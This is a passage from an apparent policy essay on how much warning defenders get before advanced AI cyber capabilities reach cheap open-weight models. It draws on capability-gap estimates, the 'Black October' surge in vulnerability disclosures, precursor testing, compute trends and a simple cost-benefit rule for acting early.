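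| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |

The last two rows come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again. AISI got its range from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results, so the true gap may be a little shorter.

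The later figure also has a weakness. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the newer GLM-5.3 a cybersecurity score of 160, between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162, but they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

A six-month buffer is enough for a company that can prepare in two months, but a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment will be six months short even if it starts on the first day. The price of running a model gives the hospital little protection. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did tasks for about $6 that had cost $15 with the closed model it matched.

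### A test in autumn 2026

Cybersecurity provided a test of the idea in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model that could carry out sophisticated hacking from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders at first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model had similar abilities. They counted five months between the two models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but their figure is close to the independent estimates.

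Defenders had a buffer and used it. Then, in October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical weaknesses that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also noted a rise in reported hacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers were using cheap open models.

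The timing fits Toner's account, but it doesn't prove that open-weight models caused the rise. Other attackers were using illicitly resold access to existing models. A surge in disclosed weaknesses is also ambiguous, because defenders may have found the weaknesses before attackers did. The number of successful attacks would be a better measure of harm.

Before the surge, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert expected a leak to speed up existing hacking trends rather than change the kind of danger. By the end of October, Lambert largely stood by this but was "nervous about it", and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Events after GLM-5.3 came out can't show what an April leak would have done, because defenders had already had their head start.

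The British agency also said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, most victims were short of the time or resources to protect themselves, and an earlier warning would have helped only those who acted on it.

Even a published security fix can help attackers. When Firefox's developers publish a fix, users don't receive it immediately. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to attacks on browsers that didn't have them yet. In cases like this, people may have only days of useful warning, however long the ability has been public.

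### Signs other than papers

Developers can test for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before a dangerous one. One example is a base model solving a hard problem once in a hundred tries. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor sooner than expected, before the next test, or the two may appear together because they have the same cause.

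The first failure is partly a question of scheduling. If the gap between the two abilities is g and developers test every T months, with T longer than g, then

P(danger arrives before any test finds the precursor) = 1 − g/T

assuming the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between tests. With a three-month gap and tests every six months, the developer gets no warning half the time. Testing every three months would fix that if the tests always found the precursor, but they don't. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which succeeded on 5% of the problems in one security test. With better supporting software, the same model succeeded on 71% at the first attempt. More frequent testing does nothing about the second kind of failure, where there is no gap at all.

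Spending on computation is harder to hide, because data centres are large and take a long time to build. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If training runs grew at that rate, a model that needed ten times as much computation as today's largest would be about 30 months away:

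9 × log₂ 10 ≈ 30

Spending on computation gives a rough date for a bigger model but doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than predicted from an earlier trend. Computation would also have given no warning of InstructGPT, which took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3. Spending is a better sign of where the frontier is going than of when an existing ability will become cheap enough for everyone.

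Companies could give the earliest warning by saying what their unreleased models can do. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the scores in the comparison before any public model did. Announcing an ability before releasing it gives people more time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this kind of warning in December when they announced the weaknesses in cryptography.

AI companies choose what to disclose and when, and lately they have been disclosing less. An announcement meant to give people more time to prepare can also leave them with less, since rivals work faster once they know that something is possible. Government review could make up for some of this. According to The Next Web, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open-source ones so far.

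### Acting early or waiting

Any of these signs can be wrong, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may impose unnecessary or ineffective measures, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected when a danger arrives quickly.

The costs on each side matter as much as the probability. If a danger has the probability p, preparing costs C, and preparation would prevent a loss L, preparing is worthwhile when

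p > C / L

About one in seven flags from the filter described earlier is right, so preparations are justified if they cost less than a seventh of the loss they would prevent. Installing security updates faster easily meets this standard, because it also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

Strict control of who can have advanced AI would need much stronger evidence. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable to some extent because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is scarce. If an AI ability gets cheaper every year, no similar scarcity will limit its spread for long.

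Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive in time to act on it. In May 2020, the university might reasonably have doubted that GPT-3 would ever become easy enough for students to use. InstructGPT would have removed much of that doubt in January 2022, but new exam rules started then could not have been ready before spring 2023, several months after students got ChatGPT.
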